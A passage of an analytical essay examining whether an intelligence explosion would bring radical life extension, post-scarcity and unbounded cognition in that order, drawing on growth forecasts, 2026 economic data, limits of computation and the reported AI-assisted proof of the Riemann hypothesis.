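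Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard growth theory allows all this. They doubt that it will happen within 10 to 15 years, because it would need several things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the goods that AI has automated.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
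- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology also improves explosively.

Their second condition repeats the weak-links argument and is probably the hardest to meet. They also suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. If incomes double over that period, growth is only 4.7 per cent a year. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. Official American forecasters still expect less than 2 per cent for the coming decade, according to Faster, Please's *AI's phony war?*.

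Much of this disagreement is about dates. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next 15 years even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about the century.

Moll has also bet that American GDP per head won't rise by 15 per cent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes odds of four to one against such a rise, which is measured from the previous peak. The criterion is well designed because anyone can check it from public statistics, it has a deadline, and measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. It is also much quicker to settle than Christiano's doubling test, which needs years of data. But it measures only growth, so an economy could pass it with millions of people still poor.

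### What the 2026 figures show

Investment moves before output does, which makes it a leading indicator. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about double that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. But investment reflects what companies believe, and they can be wrong. It can also give a false signal by raising GDP directly, since building a data centre counts as output even if nobody ever uses it.

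Adoption also precedes productivity gains, because firms have to use AI before they can benefit from it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Depth of use matters more than the number of adopters, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that in mid-2025 only 5.7 per cent of working hours involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Effects on profit come later. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

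Programming is a good example of weak links. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Here the amount of code is the leading measure and downloads are the lagging one. An observer who watched only the code would have greatly overestimated how much more software people were getting.

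Power supply indicates how fast the rest could happen. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. It says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back growth. New grid connections are a leading indicator of how much AI can run, though more efficient software can allow more AI to run on the same power.

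A boom shows up in productivity and GDP data only after it has begun, and economists still disagree about whether one began in 2025. In Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, a Stanford economist argues that productivity growth roughly doubled that year. On this view, firms had spent years reorganising around AI, which reduced their output somewhat, and were starting to benefit. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* instead estimates productivity growth at 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average, and cites research that puts it close to zero once the effect of the investment boom is removed. The neutral readings in Stanford's July tracker are more consistent with the second view.

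Jobs data also lag, but they can show changes in particular groups before the totals move. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but it did report an employment gap of 19 per cent for young workers.

### Whether distribution belongs in the definition

In Keynes's essay, the decisive change comes only when freedom from economic necessity has become so general that it alters people's duties to their neighbours. Post-scarcity in this sense depends on how output is shared as well as on how much an economy can produce, whereas an engineer might treat sharing as a separate, political problem.

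*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how output could grow quickly without everyone benefiting. In its most extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030 while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group would still earn more than before once output had risen by more than a third, which takes just over two years at that pace. But nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations would be unemployed, and higher average earnings would do little to help them.

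In Nordhaus's model, wages still grow very fast when capital takes almost all income, because even a tiny share of an enormous output is a lot. This result assumes that all workers are alike. If machines can fully replace one group of workers, that group's wages fall along with the price of the machines. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) warns that GDP, productivity and profits could look healthy while the gains fail to reach consumers, and calls the difference "Ghost GDP".

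A definition of post-scarcity, unlike one of explosive growth, should therefore include distribution, because a person who can't afford food faces scarcity no matter how much food the economy could produce.

### A measurable criterion

The most defensible criterion would combine what people can afford with how much human work it takes to produce. A country would count as post-scarcity once it had met two conditions for five years in a row:

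- The poorest tenth of households can afford what a typical household consumed in 2025, including housing and health care, without anyone in them earning a wage.
- Human labour accounts for less than a tenth of the cost of those goods, counting every stage of production.

Price statistics and household surveys could show whether the first condition has been met. For the second, Stanford's tracker already estimates how much of each dollar spent ultimately goes to capital and how much to labour, though only for some industries. As with an influenza threshold, choosing the exact numbers matters less than agreeing on them beforehand.

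Neither condition is enough alone. A generous welfare state might meet the first by taxing people who work, but it would fail the second. A country whose landlords collected nearly all the income could meet the second, because rent counts as income from capital, but its poorest households could afford very little.

Suppose the 2025 basket costs $60,000 a year and a poor household gets $12,000 from benefits and other sources besides work. If AI makes half of the basket free, the rest still costs $30,000, which is two and a half times what the household has. Cheaper AI can't close that gap, so either the government has to redistribute more or housing and care have to become cheaper.

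The criterion leaves out status goods, the best locations and anything invented after 2025, so people could meet it and still feel poor. It also doesn't cover other countries or whether people find anything worthwhile to do, which is Bostrom's main concern. It would give no early warning, because it needs five years of data and household surveys usually appear a year or more late. The most useful early sign would be a sustained fall in the price of housing and personal care, measured in hours of work, because these are among the most likely bottlenecks.

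## Unbounded cognition as a milestone

The last of the promised outcomes is thinking that grows without any effective limit. Nobody could observe that this had happened, because an AI system's ability is finite on any given date. But people can observe AI passing particular levels far above human ability, and this has probably begun in mathematics.

People who expect unbounded cognition expect different things. Some think machine intelligence has no ceiling. Others accept that it has one but think it is too high to matter in practice. Still others expect human minds to grow by joining with machines.

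### What a finite record can show

If machine intelligence has no ceiling, AI will eventually pass every level of ability. No record of past progress can prove or refute this claim. AI that has passed a thousand levels might still never pass the next one, and AI that has been stuck below a level for fifty years might pass it in year fifty-one. A deadline would make the claim testable, because "AI will pass level 500 by 2030" can turn out to be false.

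Growth that never stops can also look just like growth that will. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the usual equation for an S-curve:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is capability, k sets the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the last term has little effect and growth looks exponential. The table compares an endless exponential that doubles every year with an S-curve that has the same k and a ceiling of 10,000. Both start at 1.

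| Year | Endless growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 |

If measurements are accurate to about 10 per cent, nobody can tell an S-curve from endless growth for the first ten years. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold extends that period by another ten years. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits a record of any length as well as endless growth does. Evidence for or against a ceiling therefore has to come mainly from theory, starting with physics.

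### Energy and matter

Ordinary computer chips constantly erase information. When a circuit adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, it loses the record of which numbers it added. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, therefore allows about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second.

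If every useful operation erases a thousand bits, a gigawatt would support 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations a second. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. On those figures, a one-gigawatt reactor could power as much computing as 35 billion to 350 billion brains. The comparison doesn't measure how well software would use that computing power.

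Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible steps, which lose no information, and computers can in principle do any calculation in such steps. But real computers make mistakes, and correcting them means erasing bits, which must release heat.

Quantum mechanics sets a more basic limit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd shows that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

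No one is likely to build that machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and even with one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram.

That is still 10²⁴ times the higher estimate for a brain, but exponential growth could close the gap quickly. If the computing power of a kilogram of hardware started at that estimate and doubled every year, it would reach Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter in about 80 years and his higher limit about 36 years later.

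The speed of light limits how much a civilisation can gain by using more matter. The volume it can expand into grows at most with the cube of time. Between years 100 and 200 that volume grows eightfold, while anything that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Distance also slows a large mind down. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a computer the size of our galaxy.

Physics therefore rules out endless exponential growth in computing, but it doesn't quite rule out endless slow growth. It also allows machines enormously more powerful than any brain.

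### Limits that more computing doesn't remove

Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory could not solve some problems. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

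Turing's theorem applies to every AI that runs on a computer, but it rules out only a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It doesn't rule out answering that question for a particular program. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program searching for a counterexample never stops, and someone could still prove it without contradicting the theorem.

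Chaotic systems such as the weather set a more practical limit. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every d days, a forecast lasts about

d · log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

days. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast is useful until its error has grown a thousandfold, which takes 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add another 20 days, and instruments a million times more accurate would add 40. A perfect reasoner with the same instruments might make better use of the data, but it couldn't escape the logarithm.

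Intelligence also can't fully replace experiments. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and an observer starts with no idea of the true figure. After M heads and N tails, the observer can use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 200 flips the estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points, and halving that error takes about 800 flips in total. A more intelligent observer can't make a more accurate estimate, on average, from the same flips without already knowing something about the coin. Clinical trials have the same limitation, although a better scientist may find a more informative trial to run.

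### Ceilings that AI may reach first

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop well before it reached any of these ultimate limits:

- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of compute than some other design would.
- **Data.** Training data lack a lot of information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context.
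- **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have weaknesses that its successors inherit and can't repair.

Much recent progress has come from training that rewards answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance may plateau where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute. An AI could then be far better than people at programming but no better at judging which of two policies is wiser.

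Two explosions could therefore end at different levels of ability. A plateau might also be temporary, since a new kind of chip could restart progress that had stalled on silicon. If AI stopped improving, an observer would have to find out which limit it had reached before concluding that it would not improve further.

### How close people are to the top

If a ceiling exists, people might already be near it. The AI researcher François Chollet comes closest to arguing this. In a 2017 essay he claimed that intelligence can't grow separately from a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Improving only the brain would then be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He added that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional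 power, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in tools and institutions rather than in brains. *The Singularity is not coming*, an earlier piece by Chollet, predicted that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost line by line in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, yet people far surpass them. He also argued that needing some experience doesn't mean needing so much that progress is slow. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge of the board game Go that people had built up over generations after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky called one version of the opposing argument "bounded, therefore harmless", and answered that something with limits can still be deadly, as a supernova is even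 though its heat is finite.

Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that a single system can never quickly surpass what a whole civilisation has learned. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about medicine or politics, because it practised in a perfect simulation of the game, where every match had a clear winner. No one has a comparable simulation of the human body.

Chollet has since made the argument in a different form, which Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into general knowledge. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. He accepts that machines would still have better memory and speed, but says people can get most of those benefits from notebooks and computers. Towell objects that a notebook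 can store 500 variables without helping anyone think about all 500 at once. His example is protein folding, where a protein's shape depends on many simultaneous interactions. People struggled with this problem for decades, even with supercomputers, before the AI system AlphaFold solved it.

Hutter helped to define a perfect mind precisely. His measure scores an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it would achieve goals on average across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could approach the top score but never reach it.

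Games differ in how easily players can reach perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right moves plays as well as any superintelligence could. Perfect play is also possible in theory in chess, but no practical computer could search every line of play to the end, so there is still room to improve.

As with time horizons, a change of scale can make a bounded measure go to infinity. Suppose a chess program's score I rises steadily towards 1. The quantity 1/(1 − I) is 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, because the program's play would barely change near the end. But in a competition a tiny advantage can decide the winner, so small gains near the ceiling might still matter a great deal.

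Hutter doubts that people are near the top of his scale but can't rule it out. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a complaint by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that believers in an intelligence explosion treat the human level as a special threshold without good reason. The same complaint applies to anyone who thinks the ceiling lies just above human ability.

### The mathematics results of 2026

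On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Software confirmed the proof within a day, whereas a person reading it at ten seconds a line for eight hours a day would need about 16 years.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorem was the original hypothesis and not an easier one, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Several independently written programs then checked the reasoning. None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in it.

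The proof came much sooner than expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a different new result. The proof followed within four months, so it would have been wrong to take that failure as a sign of a ceiling.

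This is strong evidence that the best human mathematicians are not close to the limit of mathematical ability, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis was beyond human reach. On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo released a long draft proof that he had written without AI over nearly 12 years. His former doctoral adviser considered it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), but Masullo says it is far from ready. If he can complete it, AI's advantage on this problem will have been mostly speed, since Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks.

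AI may also have produced new ideas. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version combined many familiar ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the November proof looked completely different at first glance.

A success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI solved ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, and spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. The system's success rate on problems of this kind would be about 83 per cent if OpenAI tried 12 in total, but 1 per cent if it tried 1,000.

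People also disagree about how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such a system would still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because nobody has an automatic test for whether a wedding is planned well.

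### Judging answers that nobody can check

Without a proof checker, people can sometimes judge an answer by its results. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature, so they couldn't tell from the design that the machine would work, but they could easily tell once the room got cold.

Results are a good test when they come quickly and have one likely cause. They are a poor test of a plan to reform a pension system, which might take forty years to succeed or fail, with many other things affecting the outcome. In moral philosophy, it isn't clear what result would show that an answer is right. In such cases people have to judge the answer themselves, and their ability to do so is limited.

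Suppose a panel of experts scores policy advice from 0 to 10. A system slightly better than the best human adviser and a system a hundred times better both get a 10, so the scores don't show the difference between them. A better answer might even get a lower score if the panel can't follow it and marks it as a mistake.

Hutter takes this much further. He expects that ordinary people watching a society of accelerating machines would at first record what happened and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Outsiders might then be unable to recognise an intelligence explosion at all. Mathematicians working through Claude's 17 million lines are already doing something similar to this slow-motion study, but the important difference is that they know the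 conclusion is correct.

### Minds enlarged by machines

Human minds face a further obstacle to growing without limit. Hutter argues that even with a direct connection to a computer, a biological brain can take in and process only a limited amount of information. The artificial part of an enlarged mind could keep growing, but the brain would contribute a smaller and smaller share until it was superfluous. Alpöge describes a mild version of this in his account of the Riemann proof, where he chose the direction and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

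Researchers would have to compare a person working with an AI to the same AI working alone to find out whether the human mind has grown. Suppose the AI alone solves 60 of 100 hard problems and the pair solves 75. A year later, a better AI solves 90 alone, and the pair also solves 90. The pair solves 15 more problems than before, but the person no longer adds anything to the AI's score.

### Thresholds that could replace the unbounded claim

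The belief that any ceiling is too high to matter can be tested once someone specifies a purpose. For example, a ceiling on mathematical ability doesn't matter for engineering if it lies above every problem that engineers need solved. The following are examples of thresholds that AI could pass or fail to pass by a stated date.

| Threshold | How to check it |
|---|---|
| AI solves half of 100 open mathematical problems within a year | Proof-checking software |
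| AI predicts the results of 1,000 new experiments with half the average error of the best specialist teams | The experiments themselves |
| AI learns newly invented games with a tenth of the practice that talented people need | Matches against those people |
| People working with AI solve at least 10 per cent more problems than the same AI alone | Random assignment of problems to pairs and to AI alone |

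Predicting the results of experiments would test an AI's scientific judgement outside mathematics, including in fields where no one can follow its reasoning. The researchers would have to seal the predictions before starting the experiments. Some results are close to random, so even a perfect scientist might not halve the error in every field. The organisers should choose experiments where specialists disagree.

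Learning new games tests Chollet's idea of intelligence more directly than producing a mathematical proof does. A system that needed a million practice matches could fail the test even if it became unbeatable, because the test measures how efficiently it learns. If AI passed this threshold easily, it would be hard to defend the claim that people are already close to the best possible learners.

For mathematics, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* already has a set of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. A fair test would involve publishing the whole list in advance and counting the failures. It shouldn't require AI to solve every problem, because some conjectures on any such list may be impossible to prove or disprove.

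## Whether the three outcomes would come in the claimed order

The claim is that an intelligence explosion would bring radical life extension, then post-scarcity, then unbounded cognition. None of the best-known forecasters of these outcomes commits to that order, which combines several people's forecasts. The step from life extension to post-scarcity has the least support. The stronger arguments start with more capable machines, so greater cognition would come first rather than last.

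### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil comes closest to the claimed order, but his versions differ. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing. Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, would mature in the 2020s. Robots the size of blood cells would repair the body and radically extend life, and tabletop machines would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. AI would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. The Singularity would follow in 2045, once machines were redesigning themselves too fast for unenhanced people to keep up.

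In this version, the same technology brings long lives and plenty in the same decade, and the runaway self-improvement that other writers call an intelligence explosion follows. Events have already departed from this version, since doctors did not overcome most major diseases in the 2010s and nobody is close to selling a tabletop factory that makes almost anything. His date for human-level AI, by contrast, is later than 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher.

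The introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts material abundance first, then the defeat of ageing, then the enlargement of human brains. Kurzweil's summary of the book, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, discusses ageing before abundance. In it he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and longevity escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, at least for people who look after their health. He also expects renewable sources to meet all energy needs by the early 2030s and human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045. A Nautilus review of the book adds that he expects food prices to plummet by the late 2020s and a luxurious standard of living to become fairly cheap in the 2030s. In 2026 he gave 2032 for escape velocity, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*. Because these dates overlap so much, he can't be said to predict that long lives will come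 before abundance.

Only greater cognition has a clearly later date, and that date depends on a debatable choice of threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation, in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That adds 10²⁶ calculations a second each year, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so the yearly addition is a billion times larger. Kurzweil chose the later date because he thought the earlier expansion of intelligence wouldn't be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all of humanity wouldn't already be disruptive. If he had chosen that threshold, greater cognition would arrive at about the same time as escape velocity.

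A millionfold increase is also not unbounded. In 2005 Kurzweil accepted that physics limits computing, but called the limits "not very limiting".

### Forecasts that begin with machines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puts intelligence near the beginning. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do real-world tasks in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and said that with both of these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He suggested that high-bandwidth brain-computer links might exist by 2035, but gave no date for longer lives.

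Altman and Kurzweil also use "singularity" for opposite ends of the sequence. Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Kurzweil uses the word for what he expects in 2045, after long lives and plenty. A reader who combines their forecasts without noticing this could conclude that the singularity both causes the other outcomes and follows them.

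Amodei starts with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. He thinks human lifespans might then double within five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth and inequality, because corruption, weak institutions and other human constraints limit what intelligence can achieve there. He thinks copying human minds into software will probably take longer than ten years. This loosely resembles the claimed order, although being less confident about growth is different from predicting that it will come later.

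*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion that causes a technology explosion, which then causes an industrial explosion. Longer lives and material abundance could both result, and neither has to come first. Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* discusses all three outcomes as goals but gives no dates.

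The claimed sequence therefore has to borrow each step from a different place:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Machine intelligence comes before the other changes | Good, and MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Much longer lives follow within about a decade | Amodei |
| Long lives come before plenty | Only the order of topics in Kurzweil's summary, which his book's introduction reverses |
| Plenty comes before vastly greater cognition | Kurzweil, for human minds joined to machines |

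### Whether one outcome leads to the next

Long lives don't depend on abundance, because a cheap drug that slowed ageing could arrive in an otherwise unchanged economy. People would then live longer without becoming much richer, and they might even become poorer. Someone who starts work at 20, retires at 65 and dies at 80 works for 56 per cent of their life. If they lived to 110 and still retired at 65, that share would fall to 41 per cent. They would have to work until about 82 to restore it.

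Better health helps an economy but doesn't by itself bring about post-scarcity. Amodei expects the eradication of diseases such as malaria to raise productivity in poor countries, and Kurzweil describes a loop in which wealth pays for better doctors and healthier people create more wealth. But post-scarcity requires goods to take very little human labour, and improving a builder's health doesn't change how much labour a house needs.

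If anything, Kurzweil's answer to worries about overpopulation implies that plenty would come before long lives. In 2005 he argued that nanotechnology could meet the material needs of any number of people, so it wouldn't matter if they stopped dying. But at roughly the present world rate of 16 births a year per 1,000 people, a population in which nobody died would take about 44 years to double. Long lives could therefore come decades before plenty without causing an overpopulation crisis.

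Plenty requires greater machine cognition, because machines would have to do nearly all productive work. Machines slightly better and cheaper than people at every job would be enough, so plenty doesn't require cognition without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an industrial explosion would in turn supply more power and chips, which would make AI still more capable. This is the best argument for putting the most extreme levels of cognition last. But those gains in AI would depend on the factories, not on shared prosperity, since a country could devote its new output to data centres while many households stayed poor.

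Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enlarge human minds in the late 2030s by entering the brain through its blood vessels and connecting it to computers. Such devices would need years of medical research and testing in people, so this outcome might come last, even if machine minds had surpassed human ones long before.

Good's argument gives a simpler structure, in which a machine able to design better machines comes first and drives everything else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also began with superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. Combining Good's argument with the later accounts gives these dependencies:

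- Capable machines → better AI research → more capable machines
- Capable machines → experiments and trials → longer lives
- Capable machines → robots and factories → cheap goods → post-scarcity, if everyone can afford them
- Robots and factories → more chips and power → more capable machines
- Capable machines → safe brain implants → enlarged human minds

Longer lives would do little to bring about plenty or greater cognition. Longer lives and plenty are parallel results, so whichever takes less time to deliver would come first.

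### Delays that could change the order

Medical progress is limited by the time it takes to test treatments in people. Kurzweil notes that Moderna, with help from AI, found its Covid vaccine in two days. According to Amodei, regulators took nine months to approve vaccines of this type, which was much faster than usual. Even designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. Kurzweil proposes testing drugs on "simulated humans", which The News International reports he expects by 2030. That could save years on diseases that researchers already understand well. For ageing, researchers would still need to check the simulation against real people who had taken a drug for a long time.

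Regulation could delay cheap, plentiful goods more than it delays longer lives. Amodei points out that medicines usually reach patients once regulators approve them, whereas rules and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power even though the technology works. If making goods cheap and plentiful depended on new power stations and houses, planning disputes could easily take longer than a drug trial.

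Construction time matters just as much. Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, then robots running the whole supply chain to build more. Going from a million to a billion takes about ten doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even months. Reaching a billion robots would take five years if their number doubled every six months, or twenty if it doubled every two years. Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for doubling lifespans falls within that range, so either outcome could come first.

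AI might also be superhuman in only some fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest speed-ups where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow, as in drug development. They argue that technology as a whole could advance by a century in a decade even if medicine made no progress. Abundance might then come well before long lives. An AI that was brilliant at biology but couldn't control a robot's hands would reverse that order, because it could extend lives while people still did most physical work.

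### The order in which people would find out

Suppose that in 2030 people begin taking a treatment that adds 20 years to life expectancy at age 60. 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026) cites the American Social Security figure that a man of 60 can expect to live another 21.8 years at current death rates. He would live to about 82 on average without the treatment and 102 with it. The table combines this example with the earlier criterion for post-scarcity and one of the thresholds for machine cognition.

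| Outcome | When it happens | When people can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment adds 20 years to life from age 60 | From 2030 | About 2072 |
| Poor households can afford the 2025 basket, which takes little human labour to produce | From 2033 | 2039, after five years of data and a delay for surveys |
| AI solves half of 100 open mathematical problems within a year | 2036 | January 2037 |

The outcomes happen in the claimed order, but people confirm them in reverse order. By the mid-2030s, trials and death rates would provide good evidence that the treatment worked, but they couldn't show that it added 20 years rather than eight, because almost nobody would have been taking it for long enough. Amodei concedes in a note that people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without yet knowing it. 24tv.ua reports that Olshansky calls forecasts of escape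 velocity "voodoo demography".

Even the start of life extension is easy to misjudge. Kurzweil says that scientific progress already gives careful people back as much as four months for every year they live. But in the Social Security table, which holds death rates constant, a man of 61 can expect to live another 21.04 years, only nine months less than a man of 60. If Kurzweil is measuring remaining life expectancy, three of his four months could come simply from surviving the year.

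### Observations that would count against the sequence

A fair test would date each outcome from when it began, even if confirmation came much later. Observers could then disprove the claimed order long before they could confirm it. Suppose poor households met the post-scarcity criterion from 2033, and by 2039 death rates among older people were still falling by only about 0.8 per cent a year. Post-scarcity would have come before radical life extension, and observers would know this without waiting until 2072.

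If AI far exceeded human ability in most fields while death rates and poverty stayed at ordinary levels, that would count against putting cognition last. Mathematics already fits this pattern. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its computer checks in November 2026, but nobody has yet proved that any treatment extends healthy human life. A defender of the sequence could always reply that cognition isn't unbounded yet, so they would need to name a threshold beforehand.

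If researchers found a treatment for ageing with little help from AI, long lives, plenty and greater cognition might still arrive in the claimed order, but an intelligence explosion would not have brought the long lives. Even if all three arrived in that order, this would not prove that each led to the next. Long lives might come before plenty simply because factories took longer to build than drugs took to test.
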